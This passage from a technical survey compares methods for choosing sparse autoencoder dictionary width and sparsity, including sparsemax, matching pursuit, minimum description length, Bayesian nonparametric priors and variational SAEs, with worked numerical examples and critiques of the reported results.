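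Ordinary attention converts scores with a softmax, which gives every latent a positive weight. Sparsemax can give weights of exactly zero. For a list of scores $u$, it finds the closest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1:

$$\min_{p}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|p - u\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Let $\tau$ be the Lagrange multiplier for the sum. Setting the derivative to zero for any latent with a positive weight gives $p_i = u_i - \tau$. A latent whose score is at or below $\tau$ can't have a positive weight, so its weight is zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

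$$p_i = \max(u_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $m$ latents are active, their weights $u_i - \tau$ must add up to 1, which determines the threshold:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{active}} u_i - 1}{m}$$

The algorithm finds $m$ by sorting the scores from highest to lowest and adding latents one at a time, recalculating the threshold $\tau$ after each addition. It stops when the newest latent's score is at or below $\tau$.

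If the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the first two latents give $\tau = (1.8 - 1)/2 = 0.4$, and 0.8 is above that. Adding the third gives $\tau = 0.3$, and 0.1 is below that, so only the first two latents stay active, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the first two latents give $\tau = 0.75$. The second score is below that, so only the first latent stays active, with a weight of 1.

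Wang and colleagues interpret many similar scores as a sign that an input contains many concepts, and one dominant score as a sign of a pure concept. This is plausible if each concept has exactly one latent, but if the dictionary contains three near-copies of a latent for dogs, a picture of a single dog produces three similar scores and the method keeps all three latents. For an input with one strong and one weak concept, the method may keep only the latent for the strong one.

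The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving the first set to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 keeps all three latents, while multiplying it by six keeps only one. If a stronger activation raises all scores in proportion, it can therefore get fewer latents, whereas under BatchTopK it would tend to get more. The SAE learns this scale, and its loss doesn't reward sparsity, so the typical number of active latents depends on which scale gives the best reconstruction.

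Because the weights always add up to 1, a latent's weight also depends on the other latents' scores. A latent with a score of 1.0 has a weight of 1 if all other scores are zero, but only 0.6 if one of them is 0.8. The weight is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a concept is present, which is a problem when comparing a latent's activation across inputs.

#### A mean of 24

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs. They used CLIP to classify images using only the few latents most often active for each class. With ten latents per class, accuracy on ImageNet was 22% for a ReLU SAE and 42% for their SAE. Sparsemax accounts for most of this difference, since adding it to an otherwise ordinary SAE gave 40%, while attention without sparsemax gave 24%.

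The sparsemax SAE used 24 latents per input on average, fewer than the 32 that Wang and colleagues had given their TopK and BatchTopK baselines. They retrained both baselines with $k = 24$ and tested them on photographs of food. BatchTopK's accuracy improved at every number of latents they tried, though often only slightly. TopK improved with five, ten or 50 latents per class but got worse with one latent per class and with the whole dictionary, where its accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. The sparsemax SAE was still more accurate than both retrained baselines. At ten latents per class, it reached 59%, compared with 50% for BatchTopK and 43% for TopK.

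This is the matched comparison that AdaptiveK lacks, although it covers only one dataset and the sparsemax SAE also has a different architecture. Wang and colleagues also recommend using the sparsemax average as a guide for setting $k$ in other SAEs. Results for only two values of $k$ are weak evidence for this, because 16 or 20 might have done even better. Tests that use only a few latents may also favour sparser SAEs, which put more of the information about an image into each latent.

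The results on text are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 Small, the sparsemax SAE had the lowest reconstruction error at all four widths, but the tables don't give its L0, so it may have used more latents. Normalised error on web text was 0.005 with 3,072 latents, 0.038 with 6,144, 0.004 with 12,288 and 0.039 with 24,576. Extra latents shouldn't make reconstruction almost ten times worse and then better again, so something other than width was probably affecting these runs.

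With this method, the researcher no longer sets $k$ or $\lambda$ but still picks the width. The researcher also can't set L0 directly, which is inconvenient if the learned value is too low.

### Adding latents until the error is small enough

In the methods so far, an SAE scores all latents at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, selects them one after another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into the encoder of an SAE, which they call MP-SAE. It starts with the activation minus a constant vector as its residual, the part still to be explained, and repeats three steps:

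1. Compare the residual $r^{(t)}$ with every decoder direction and select the latent $j$ whose direction matches it best.
2. Set that latent's contribution to the inner product $v_j^\top r^{(t)}$.
3. Subtract the contribution from the residual: $r^{(t+1)} = r^{(t)} - (v_j^\top r^{(t)})\,v_j$.

Because each direction has a length of 1, the squared error after a step is

$$\|r^{(t+1)}\|_2^2 = \|r^{(t)}\|_2^2 - (v_j^\top r^{(t)})^2$$

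The last term is a square, so the error cannot increase. The new residual is also perpendicular to the latent just selected. Using that latent again immediately would therefore not reduce the error, though the algorithm may do so later.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Let two overlapping directions be $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and let the activation be $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 = (1.4, 0.3)$. Its inner products with the two directions are 1.4 and 1.3. Matching pursuit first selects $v_1$ with a contribution of 1.4, which leaves a residual of $(0, 0.3)$ and a squared error of 0.09. It then selects $v_2$ with a contribution of 0.18, which reduces the squared error to 0.058.

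An SAE that used the original inner products for both latents would count the overlap twice. Its reconstruction would be $1.4\,v_1 + 1.3\,v_2$, and adding the second latent would raise the error from 0.09 to 1.31. A TopK encoder learns to avoid this for the $k$ used in training, but not necessarily for other values. Costa and colleagues found that raising $k$ after training could make TopK SAEs for DINOv2, an image model, worse, while MP-SAE improved with every extra latent.

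The example also shows the weakness of a greedy method. The true amounts are 1 and 0.5, but after two steps the algorithm has 1.4 and 0.18, because the first step also assigned the first latent the part of the second that overlaps with it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that matching pursuit doesn't guarantee the best overall combination. It is also inherently slower, since selecting 100 latents means comparing 100 successive residuals with the dictionary.

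#### Reported results

Costa and colleagues built MP-SAE for features in a hierarchy. They expect general and specific concepts to lie in perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level may overlap. On synthetic data with 20 such concepts, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed specific concepts with their general ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations within a level. MP-SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels when the overlap was low or moderate, but did worse when it was high.

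On four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity. Its dictionary directions overlapped more than theirs, but the latents it selected together for an input overlapped less. When trained on images and captions together, it also learned more latents that respond to both, while the other SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each. The results for language models are preliminary. Better reconstruction is also only weak evidence that MP-SAE finds the right concepts, because matching pursuit SAEs recovered the features in *SynthSAEBench* poorly.

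#### The stopping rule

MP-SAE isn't adaptive during training. Its encoder runs for a fixed number of steps $T$ on every input, much as TopK uses a fixed $k$, although the number of active latents can be smaller if the algorithm selects one twice. The adaptivity comes afterwards. Since extra steps never raise the error, Costa and colleagues point out that a user can choose a target for reconstruction and let the number of latents follow from it. A simple version of this rule stops at the first step where

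$$\|r^{(t)}\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon\,\|r^{(0)}\|_2^2$$

Of the four methods, this one has the most explicit measure. The number of steps is the reconstruction need for this dictionary and tolerance $\varepsilon$, and involves no estimate of complexity. But the researcher has to choose $\varepsilon$ instead of $k$. In the two-direction example, a tolerance of 5% stops the algorithm after one latent and 3% stops it after two, although the activation contains two features in both cases. The main experiments vary the number of steps for all inputs together, so they don't show how well a tolerance would divide latents between inputs. With a strict tolerance, matching pursuit can also keep adding latents to fit noise after it has explained the features.

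## Comparing dictionary sizes by description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle can provide a rule both for when matching pursuit should stop adding latents and for when a researcher should stop widening a dictionary. Under MDL, the best of several models of the same data is the one that allows the data to be written down in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model itself. A latent is therefore worth including only if it shortens the rest of the description by more bits than it adds.

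Compression here measures how much regularity a model has captured, because the code for the data can omit any pattern the model already contains. An ideal code gives an event with probability $p$ a length of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more probable events get shorter codes.

### From image patches to SAEs

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used this principle to learn dictionaries for small patches of photographs. They added up the bits needed to encode the reconstruction errors, the coefficients and the dictionary. Each dictionary direction, or atom, took $m \log_2 n$ bits, where $m$ is the number of pixels in a patch and $n$ is the number of patches. They started with up to 512 atoms and removed those that increased the total. For one test photograph, 200 atoms remained.

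The total number of bits also determined the sparsity. The encoder, a variant of matching pursuit, added an atom to a patch's code only if doing so reduced that total, so the number of active atoms could differ from patch to patch.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, also grew dictionaries from nothing, one atom at a time, until the total stopped falling. They compared three ways of searching for the best size on a single photograph, which takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed:

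| Search | Atoms | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start large and prune | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Grow, with full training after each new atom | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Grow, with brief training after each new atom | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its description is less than 2% shorter, so a small dictionary compresses nearly as well. Because the description lengths are so close, the search procedure can affect the estimated number of concepts more than the data do.

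### Counting the bits of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the minimum description length (MDL) principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to someone who will accept errors up to a set tolerance. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active latents and their values. An MDL-SAE is the SAE that gives the shortest description within that tolerance.

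Picking out one latent from a dictionary of width $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its activation takes another $B$ bits, depending on how finely the sender rounds it. With L0 active latents, the description length per token is therefore at most

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. At a width of 16,384 and with $B = 7$, an active latent takes 21 bits, so doubling the width shortens the description only if L0 falls by more than about 4.5%. Minimising L0 at a fixed error leaves out these extra bits, so it always favours wider dictionaries.

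For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues took a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. They assumed 8-bit activations, which need only 7 bits because an SAE's activations are never negative. The formula gives $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 original activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison unfairly favors the SAE. Its reconstruction explains 93% of the variance, while the dense code loses almost nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. An ideal dense code that also lost 7% of the variance would need at most $768 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1,470 bits. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in accuracy.

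The paper also considers the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Identifying the one active latent takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 more, for a total of 2,006. The paper reports 13,993 because it multiplies by 7 instead of adding. The SAE's description is shorter than either figure.

### A choice between three widths

Suppose that three SAEs for a model with 768-dimensional activations have the same reconstruction error, and that $B = 7$. The formula so far leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. At 16 bits per number, each latent's direction takes 12,288 bits, and the table spreads this cost over a sample of 10 million tokens:

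| Width | L0 | Bits for the active latents | Share of the dictionary | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 60 | 1,260 | 20 | 1,280 |
| 131,072 | 50 | 1,200 | 161 | 1,361 |
| 1,048,576 | 48 | 1,296 | 1,288 | 2,584 |

The middle-width SAE has the shortest description length when the dictionary is excluded. Going from there to a million latents saves only two active latents per token, and each of the remaining 48 takes more bits to describe. Including the dictionary in the total makes the narrowest SAE the shortest to describe.

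The result depends on the sample size. The two narrower SAEs have equal total description lengths at about 23 million tokens, and the middle one has the shorter total for larger samples. With a billion tokens, the number on which Bussmann and colleagues trained each of their SAEs, the dictionary adds less than 2 bits per token to the middle SAE's description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's contribution because it becomes negligible in a large enough sample.

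The result also depends on the code. The formula is an upper bound because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the active latents, which carries no information. Sending only the set, as Ramírez and Sapiro did, saves $\log_2(L_0!)$ bits, which is 272 bits at an L0 of 60 and 214 at 50. Excluding the bits for the dictionary itself, the two narrower SAEs then need 988 and 986 bits, so the middle one's lead shrinks from 60 bits to 2. The simple formula can therefore rule out extreme sizes, but it isn't precise enough to choose between close candidates.

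The sender can also leave out dead latents, which shortens the description. If half of the 131,072 latents never fire on the sample, the middle SAE needs only about 1,231 bits by the simple formula, including its dictionary, and is ahead again even at 10 million tokens.

### The full procedure, tested on digits

For actual comparisons, Ayonrinde and colleagues replace the upper bound with an estimate from the data:

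1. Choose a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' activations more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded activations, which is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for them, and add up the results.
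5. Pick the SAE with the smallest sum.

If $p_{i\alpha}$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ has the rounded activation $\alpha$ (including zero), the sum in step 4 is

$$H = -\sum_i \sum_\alpha p_{i\alpha} \log_2 p_{i\alpha}$$

The description length is summed over latents separately because a code that exploited arbitrary interactions between them could be shorter, but would make it impossible to interpret one latent without looking at the others.

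They tried the procedure on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared combinations of width and L0 that reached the same mean squared error of about 0.015 on test images. Rounding to roughly 5 bits per active latent changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between the SAEs.

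Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because so many activations had to be encoded. Their latents were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering much of the image. Wide SAEs with a low L0 had long descriptions because identifying each active latent took many bits, and their latents looked almost like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents were longer strokes that several digits could share.

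The result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break up digits. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, and the data were simple images with no list of true features. Earlier synthetic experiments by Trenton Bricken and others, which Ayonrinde and colleagues cite, give more direct support for using the method to find the width. In those experiments, a similar dip in entropy occurred at the dictionary size with the correct number of features.

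### When the shortest description mixes concepts

Description length can discourage some of the combined latents that a low L0 rewards. Suppose that two concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", each occur in 10% of inputs and are either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together, for red things that aren't triangles, triangles that aren't red, and red triangles:

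| How often both occur | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three latents have a lower L0 than the two clean latents, whether the concepts are independent or usually occur together. When the concepts are independent, the three latents give a longer description, so minimising bits keeps the two clean latents. When the concepts usually occur together, the three latents also give the shorter description, so minimising bits favours including the combined latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a reasonable rule for when a split is worthwhile. It is reasonable for compression, but the studied model may still represent the two concepts separately, even if they occur together very often.

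Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) make this objection more generally in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. In one of their toy experiments, an SAE with three latents, two of them active at a time, had to represent four concepts. Its latents were almost clean at first, but training turned them into mixtures of concepts because this lowered the error. They prove that whenever the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any clean SAE that reconstructs at least as well must have a higher L0. The proof assumes perpendicular concepts and counts active latents rather than bits, so it doesn't apply directly to MDL-SAEs. However, the second row of the table shows that counting bits doesn't remove the problem.

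The standard calculation also favors absorption, in which the latent for a general concept does not fire on a special case that has its own latent. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. If the "animal" latent fires on all animals and a "bird" latent also fires on birds, their entropies add up to 0.755 bits. If the "animal" latent does not fire on birds, the total falls to 0.573 bits.

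For such cases, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a different code that sends the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active. In this example the code needs 0.569 bits, less than 1% below what absorption needs, and it keeps the general latent intact. It requires an SAE whose encoder and decoder both contain the hierarchy.

### What the user still decides

The error tolerance matters most, because the best width can change with it. One SAE may have the shorter description when a large error is acceptable, and another when it isn't. A user who wants a coarse overview for one purpose and fine detail for another may therefore need two SAEs. Choosing a width by description length is still subjective, but much of the subjectivity is now in the choice of tolerance.

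In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by how much lost variance particular tasks can withstand. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and checked when simple classifiers trained on them began to fail. Image classification and segmentation were hardly affected until 20% of the variance was lost, while depth estimation required keeping about 90%. They then compared description lengths at variance losses of 20% and 10%. This justifies the tolerance only for someone who has particular tasks in mind.

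Precision can also change the ranking. With 16 bits per activation instead of 7, the SAE with 131,072 latents in the invented example has a shorter description than the narrowest one even at 10 million tokens (1,811 bits against 1,820), because it has fewer activations to encode. Step 3 of the procedure sets the precision from the tolerance, but applies the same rounding to every latent. The model may use fine gradations in some latents and only whether others are on or off. The entropy calculation partly allows for this, since a latent that takes only two values needs at most one bit per input, but it doesn't show which gradations the model uses.

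The procedure also requires training a set of SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues consider its main limitation. They suggest adding the entropy to the training loss so that a single run could minimise it directly.

### Use since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a language-model SAE width chosen with the full procedure. The GPT-2 calculation describes one existing SAE and doesn't compare widths. A first test could require little training, because suites such as Gemma Scope 2 already offer SAEs with several widths and L0 values for the same layer. Comparing widths at equal error would still require interpolating between these SAEs.

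The closest application is to images, where Fel and colleagues used description length to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose latents come in blocks, each meant for a concept that occupies several dimensions. They counted the bits needed to describe the active latents and the dictionary, plus those needed to correct the remaining error down to the tolerance, which makes SAEs with different errors comparable. Blocks save bits because the sender identifies a whole group of latents at once. Choosing 10 of 10,000 blocks takes about 111 bits, while choosing 30 of 30,000 separate latents takes about 338. At every width and sparsity they tried, blocks of more than one dimension gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. Description length thus helped them choose the block size, but they did not use it to choose a width.

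Other methods penalize atoms during training instead of comparing finished dictionaries. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for each atom equal to its largest coefficient in the data. This pushes all the coefficients of atoms that contribute little towards zero. On image patches, their method used fewer than a tenth of the available atoms. They interpret the penalty as the dictionary's description length, but the analogy is loose because the number of bits needed to send an atom doesn't depend on how strongly it is used. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the same kind of penalty similarly and uses it to compress the visual representations in models that process images and text.

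## Inferring the dictionary size during training

Choosing a width by description length requires training a separate SAE for every candidate width. One could instead estimate the number of latents along with the decoder directions in a single training run. Statisticians developed methods for this long before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and tested them mainly on images and gene measurements.

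### The Indian buffet process

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers before any data come in. If the size of the dictionary is unknown, the prior has to allow any number of atoms. The Indian buffet process is a prior of this kind. Knowles and Ghahramani (2011), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling*, explain it as a line of customers at a buffet with endless dishes. Their customers are measured genes. For an SAE, the customers would be inputs and the dishes would be atoms:

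1. The first input uses a random number of atoms, drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean $\alpha$.
2. Input $n$ uses each existing atom with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of earlier inputs that used it.
3. Input $n$ then adds a Poisson number of new atoms, with mean $\alpha/n$.

Mean L0 stays at $\alpha$ throughout. Before input $n$ arrives, the $n-1$ earlier inputs have used $\alpha$ atoms each on average, so the counts $m$ add up to about $(n-1)\alpha$. Input $n$ therefore uses an average of $\alpha(n-1)/n$ existing atoms and adds $\alpha/n$ new ones, which makes $\alpha$. The expected size of the dictionary after $N$ inputs is the sum of all the additions:

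$$\alpha\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right) = \alpha H_N$$

The harmonic number $H_N$ grows logarithmically with $N$. For a billion inputs, it is about 21.3, so with $\alpha = 50$ the expected dictionary size is about 1,065 atoms. Increasing the total to ten billion inputs would add only about 115 more. Public SAEs with a similar L0 have between 16,000 and a million latents.

The dictionary stays small because the process makes the expected frequency of atoms fall exponentially with rank. The $i$-th most common atom has expected frequency $(\alpha/(\alpha+1))^i$, which halves every 35 ranks when $\alpha = 50$. The latents that Ayonrinde measured in GPT-2 SAEs instead follow a Zipf curve, so their frequency halves only when the rank roughly doubles.

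Inferring $\alpha$ from the data doesn't remove the conflict. Knowles and Ghahramani place a prior on $\alpha$ and update it from the number of atoms in use, so the estimate is roughly that number divided by $H_N$. For an SAE with 16,384 live latents after a billion inputs and a mean L0 of 50, this estimate would be about 770, while matching the L0 would require an $\alpha$ of 50.

### Separating the two counts

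A second parameter allows the dictionary size to change while mean L0 stays fixed. In this version, input $n$ uses an existing atom with probability $m/(b+n-1)$ and adds $a/(b+n-1)$ new atoms on average. Mean L0 is then $a/b$, and a larger $b$ makes inputs share fewer atoms. Setting $b = 1$ gives the original process. With $a/b$ held at 50, raising $b$ from 1 to 20 increases the expected dictionary size from 1,065 atoms to about 17,800.

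The total still grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. A power-law extension changes this by subtracting a discount $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, from each atom's count. Starting from the original process, the probability of using an existing atom falls from $m/n$ to $(m-\sigma)/n$, and new atoms make up the difference, so mean L0 remains $\alpha$. The expected total becomes approximately

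$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\left(\frac{N^\sigma}{\Gamma(1+\sigma)} - 1\right)$$

where $\Gamma(1+\sigma)$ is a constant close to 0.9 for the values below. All of these versions have a mean L0 of 50:

| Version of the process | Expected atoms after a billion inputs |
|---|---|
| Original | 1,065 |
| Two-parameter, $b = 20$ | 17,800 |
| Power law, $\sigma = 1/4$ | 39,000 |
| Power law, $\sigma = 1/2$ | 3.6 million |
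| Power law, $\sigma = 2/3$ | 83 million |

Under the power law, frequency falls with rank as $i^{-1/\sigma}$, so the last row corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. These are prior expectations, and the data can change them. But the rows differ almost entirely in their number of very rare atoms, for which the data provide the least evidence. A researcher who can't say whether $\sigma$ is nearer to a quarter or a half has little prior knowledge of the dictionary's size.

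### A beta process for image patches

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, use the two-parameter process in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. They give each of $K$ candidate atoms its own probability of use:

$$\pi_k \sim \text{Beta}\left(\frac{a}{K},\; \frac{b(K-1)}{K}\right)$$

A beta distribution describes a number between 0 and 1. For large $K$, this one makes nearly all the probabilities $\pi_k$ close to zero and a few noticeably larger. Atom $k$ is active on each input with probability $\pi_k$ and has a random weight when active. As $K$ goes to infinity, the distribution of L0 approaches a Poisson distribution with mean $a/b$, as in the two-parameter buffet.

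To fit the model, Zhou and colleagues mostly use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each unknown given the current values of all the others. Afterwards they keep the atoms that the data use and discard the rest. They find that most settings of $a$ and $b$ have little influence on the result, so the data determine the average L0. The formula shows why. If $m_k$ of $N$ inputs use atom $k$, the updated distribution of its probability is

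$$\text{Beta}\left(\frac{a}{K} + m_k,\; \frac{b(K-1)}{K} + N - m_k\right)$$

The prior's $a/K$ term makes almost no difference when $m_k$ is 10,000, but it can still matter when $m_k$ is zero or one. Common atoms dominate L0, while rare ones largely determine the size of the dictionary, so the estimate of L0 should be more robust to the prior than the estimate of size.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to small image patches, typically 8 by 8 pixels, to remove noise, fill in missing pixels and reconstruct images from a small number of measurements. They report markedly better results than standard methods on the last task. The model also estimates the noise level, which many earlier methods needed in advance to decide when to stop adding atoms to a patch. All three tasks test reconstruction accuracy, so good results don't establish that the inferred number of atoms is right.

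Sampling also makes it difficult to discover new atoms. The prior's rate for new atoms was so small that Knowles and Ghahramani's sampler very rarely proposed any, and they had to raise the rate by hand. In an Indian buffet process with $\alpha = 50$, the billionth input has a one in 20 million chance of adding an atom.

### Pruning and growing

Instead of allowing infinitely many atoms, a researcher can start with more than the data should need and let the fit remove the surplus. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, do this by automatic relevance determination. Each atom $g_k$ has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with its own precision $\gamma_k$:

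$$g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \gamma_k^{-1} I)$$

If an atom does little to explain the data, fitting raises its precision, which shrinks the atom towards zero length and so removes it from the model. The fitting criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of the atoms and coefficients. It penalizes unnecessary atoms, much as description length does.

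Berkes and colleagues first tested the method on two-dimensional data from three sources, with directions 60 degrees apart. Starting from seven atoms, it recovered the correct three at every sparsity level except the highest, where it kept five. The same approximation was less reliable for choosing the sparsity level, because it favoured codes that were too dense. They therefore compared sparsity levels with a slower sampling method, which came close to the true value.

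On natural images, Berkes and colleagues found that extremely sparse codes fit best, but that the best dictionary was only modestly overcomplete. The Qwen suite of SAEs, by contrast, uses at least 16 times as many latents as dimensions. However, their result is for one assumed distribution of the coefficients, the Student-t, which makes most coefficients small but not exactly zero. The best size could be different under another distribution, or for data with more kinds of structure than small image patches.

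Growing a dictionary during training avoids guessing an upper limit on its size. In *Metalearning* (2021), Fekri, Safavi and colleagues start with 50 atoms and process image patches in sequence. When the mean reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, a controller adds between 5 and 35 random atoms. If the error stays above the threshold, the controller learns to add more atoms the next time the error is that high. Earlier patches get a coefficient of zero for each new atom, so their codes don't have to be recalculated.

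The controller kept the error near its target on 400 patches from 100 photographs. But the user still chooses the threshold, and a stricter threshold requires more atoms, so the final size is the number of atoms needed for the chosen accuracy. A rare structure might never cause the controller to add an atom, because it affects the mean error too little.

### Ordering the units by cost

SOSAE builds pruning into the training of a neural autoencoder. Modi and colleagues add what they call a push loss to the reconstruction error:

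$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1+\alpha)^k\, |h_k|$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of the unit in position $k$, and $\alpha$ is now the growth rate of the penalty. With an illustrative rate of 1%, the penalty on a given activation is 2.5 times as large in position 94 as it would be without the positional factor, and more than 50 times as large in position 400. Training therefore moves useful activity towards the early positions, where the penalty is smaller, and the units in late positions stop activating.

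Modi and colleagues trained SOSAE on four image datasets and compared it with five other autoencoders, including L1 and TopK versions. A single-layer classifier then had to recognise the images from the hidden units. TopK was the strongest alternative on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Units at the start | Units SOSAE kept | SOSAE accuracy | TopK accuracy, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 400 | 94 | 97.58% | 97.58% |
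| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 208 | 46.79% | 46.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 256 | 24.05% | 22.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,024 | 239 | 8.46% | 8.37% |

On MNIST, SOSAE arrived at 94 units, close to the 88 found by a grid search that trained 784 autoencoders of different sizes and picked the bend in the error curve. SOSAE used about 1/130 of the grid search's computation.

The dictionary size still depends on the growth rate, for which the paper gives no value. In a simplified case where every unit reduces the error by the same amount per unit of activation, units survive up to the position where the penalty exceeds that reduction. With a growth rate of 1%, doubling the error reduction adds only about 70 surviving units, whereas halving the growth rate roughly doubles their number. The researcher's choice of growth rate can therefore affect the inferred size more than the data do.

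Even where the setting works well, the size reflects how hard the images are to reconstruct. SOSAE kept more units when Modi and colleagues hid random parts of the images, even though the images showed the same digits. Their autoencoders also have fewer units than the images have pixels, while an SAE needs more latents than its input has dimensions.

### A variational SAE

Zhou, Berkes, Fekri, Modi and their colleagues all developed their size-changing methods on images. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also tested their model, VAEase, on language-model activations. VAEase adapts a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent, and the VAE draws the latent's value $z_j$ at random from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

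Training a VAE balances reconstruction against a penalty for departing from pure noise, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Latents that help with reconstruction become precise, with $\sigma_j$ near 0, and the others remain noise. In an ordinary VAE, that noise would spoil the reconstruction unless the decoder ignored the latent. The decoder has the same weights for every input, so it tends to ignore a latent either always or never. VAEase removes the noise separately for each input:

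$$\tilde{z}_j = (1 - \sigma_j(x))\, z_j$$

A noisy latent contributes almost nothing, while a precise one passes through nearly unchanged, so different inputs can use different latents. The model also learns the balance between reconstruction and the penalty, so the researcher sets neither $\lambda$ nor $k$.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the data lie on several manifolds, the best possible VAEase uses as many latents on each manifold as that manifold has dimensions. The proof requires the width, which the researcher sets beforehand, to be at least the sum of those dimensions. VAEase therefore adapts the number of latents it uses for each input, but not the dictionary size. The number it recovers is the number of dimensions, which can differ from the number of concepts.

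On synthetic data with three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase found 5, 4 and 4 dimensions, while an L1 SAE found 10, 11 and 8. Lu and colleagues then trained on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model, each with 512 dimensions:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Mean active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK SAE, $k = 30$ | 45.1 | 30.0 |
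| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had both the lowest error and the fewest active latents, and the same was true on embeddings of Yelp reviews. The number of active latents depends on the cutoff between active and inactive, which Lu and colleagues set using a variance criterion. They treat the meaning of the latents as out of scope.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) independently tested VAEase in *ELROND*. They trained a small image generator on shapes with 3, 4 or 6 varying attributes and used VAEase to estimate how many directions in its conditioning input mattered. The estimates were 3, 4 and 8. Moving along the two extra directions changed the images six to nine times as much as moving along random ones, so the generator responded to them. In this case, the estimate of 8 described the trained generator better than the designers' list of 6 attributes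 did.

### Why latents die

A simpler way to infer the dictionary size is to train a very wide SAE and count the live latents. This works only if latents die because they aren't needed to reconstruct the data, but they can also die for other reasons. In a ReLU SAE, a latent whose encoder output is negative on every input has an activation of zero and receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a latent that never ranks among the top $k$.

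Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that overlapping decoder directions are a major cause of dead latents. If two directions are almost parallel, a tiny change in the input can switch which of them belongs in the best sparse code. An SAE's encoder, with one linear layer and a ReLU, has trouble reproducing these sudden switches, so some latents drop out of use.

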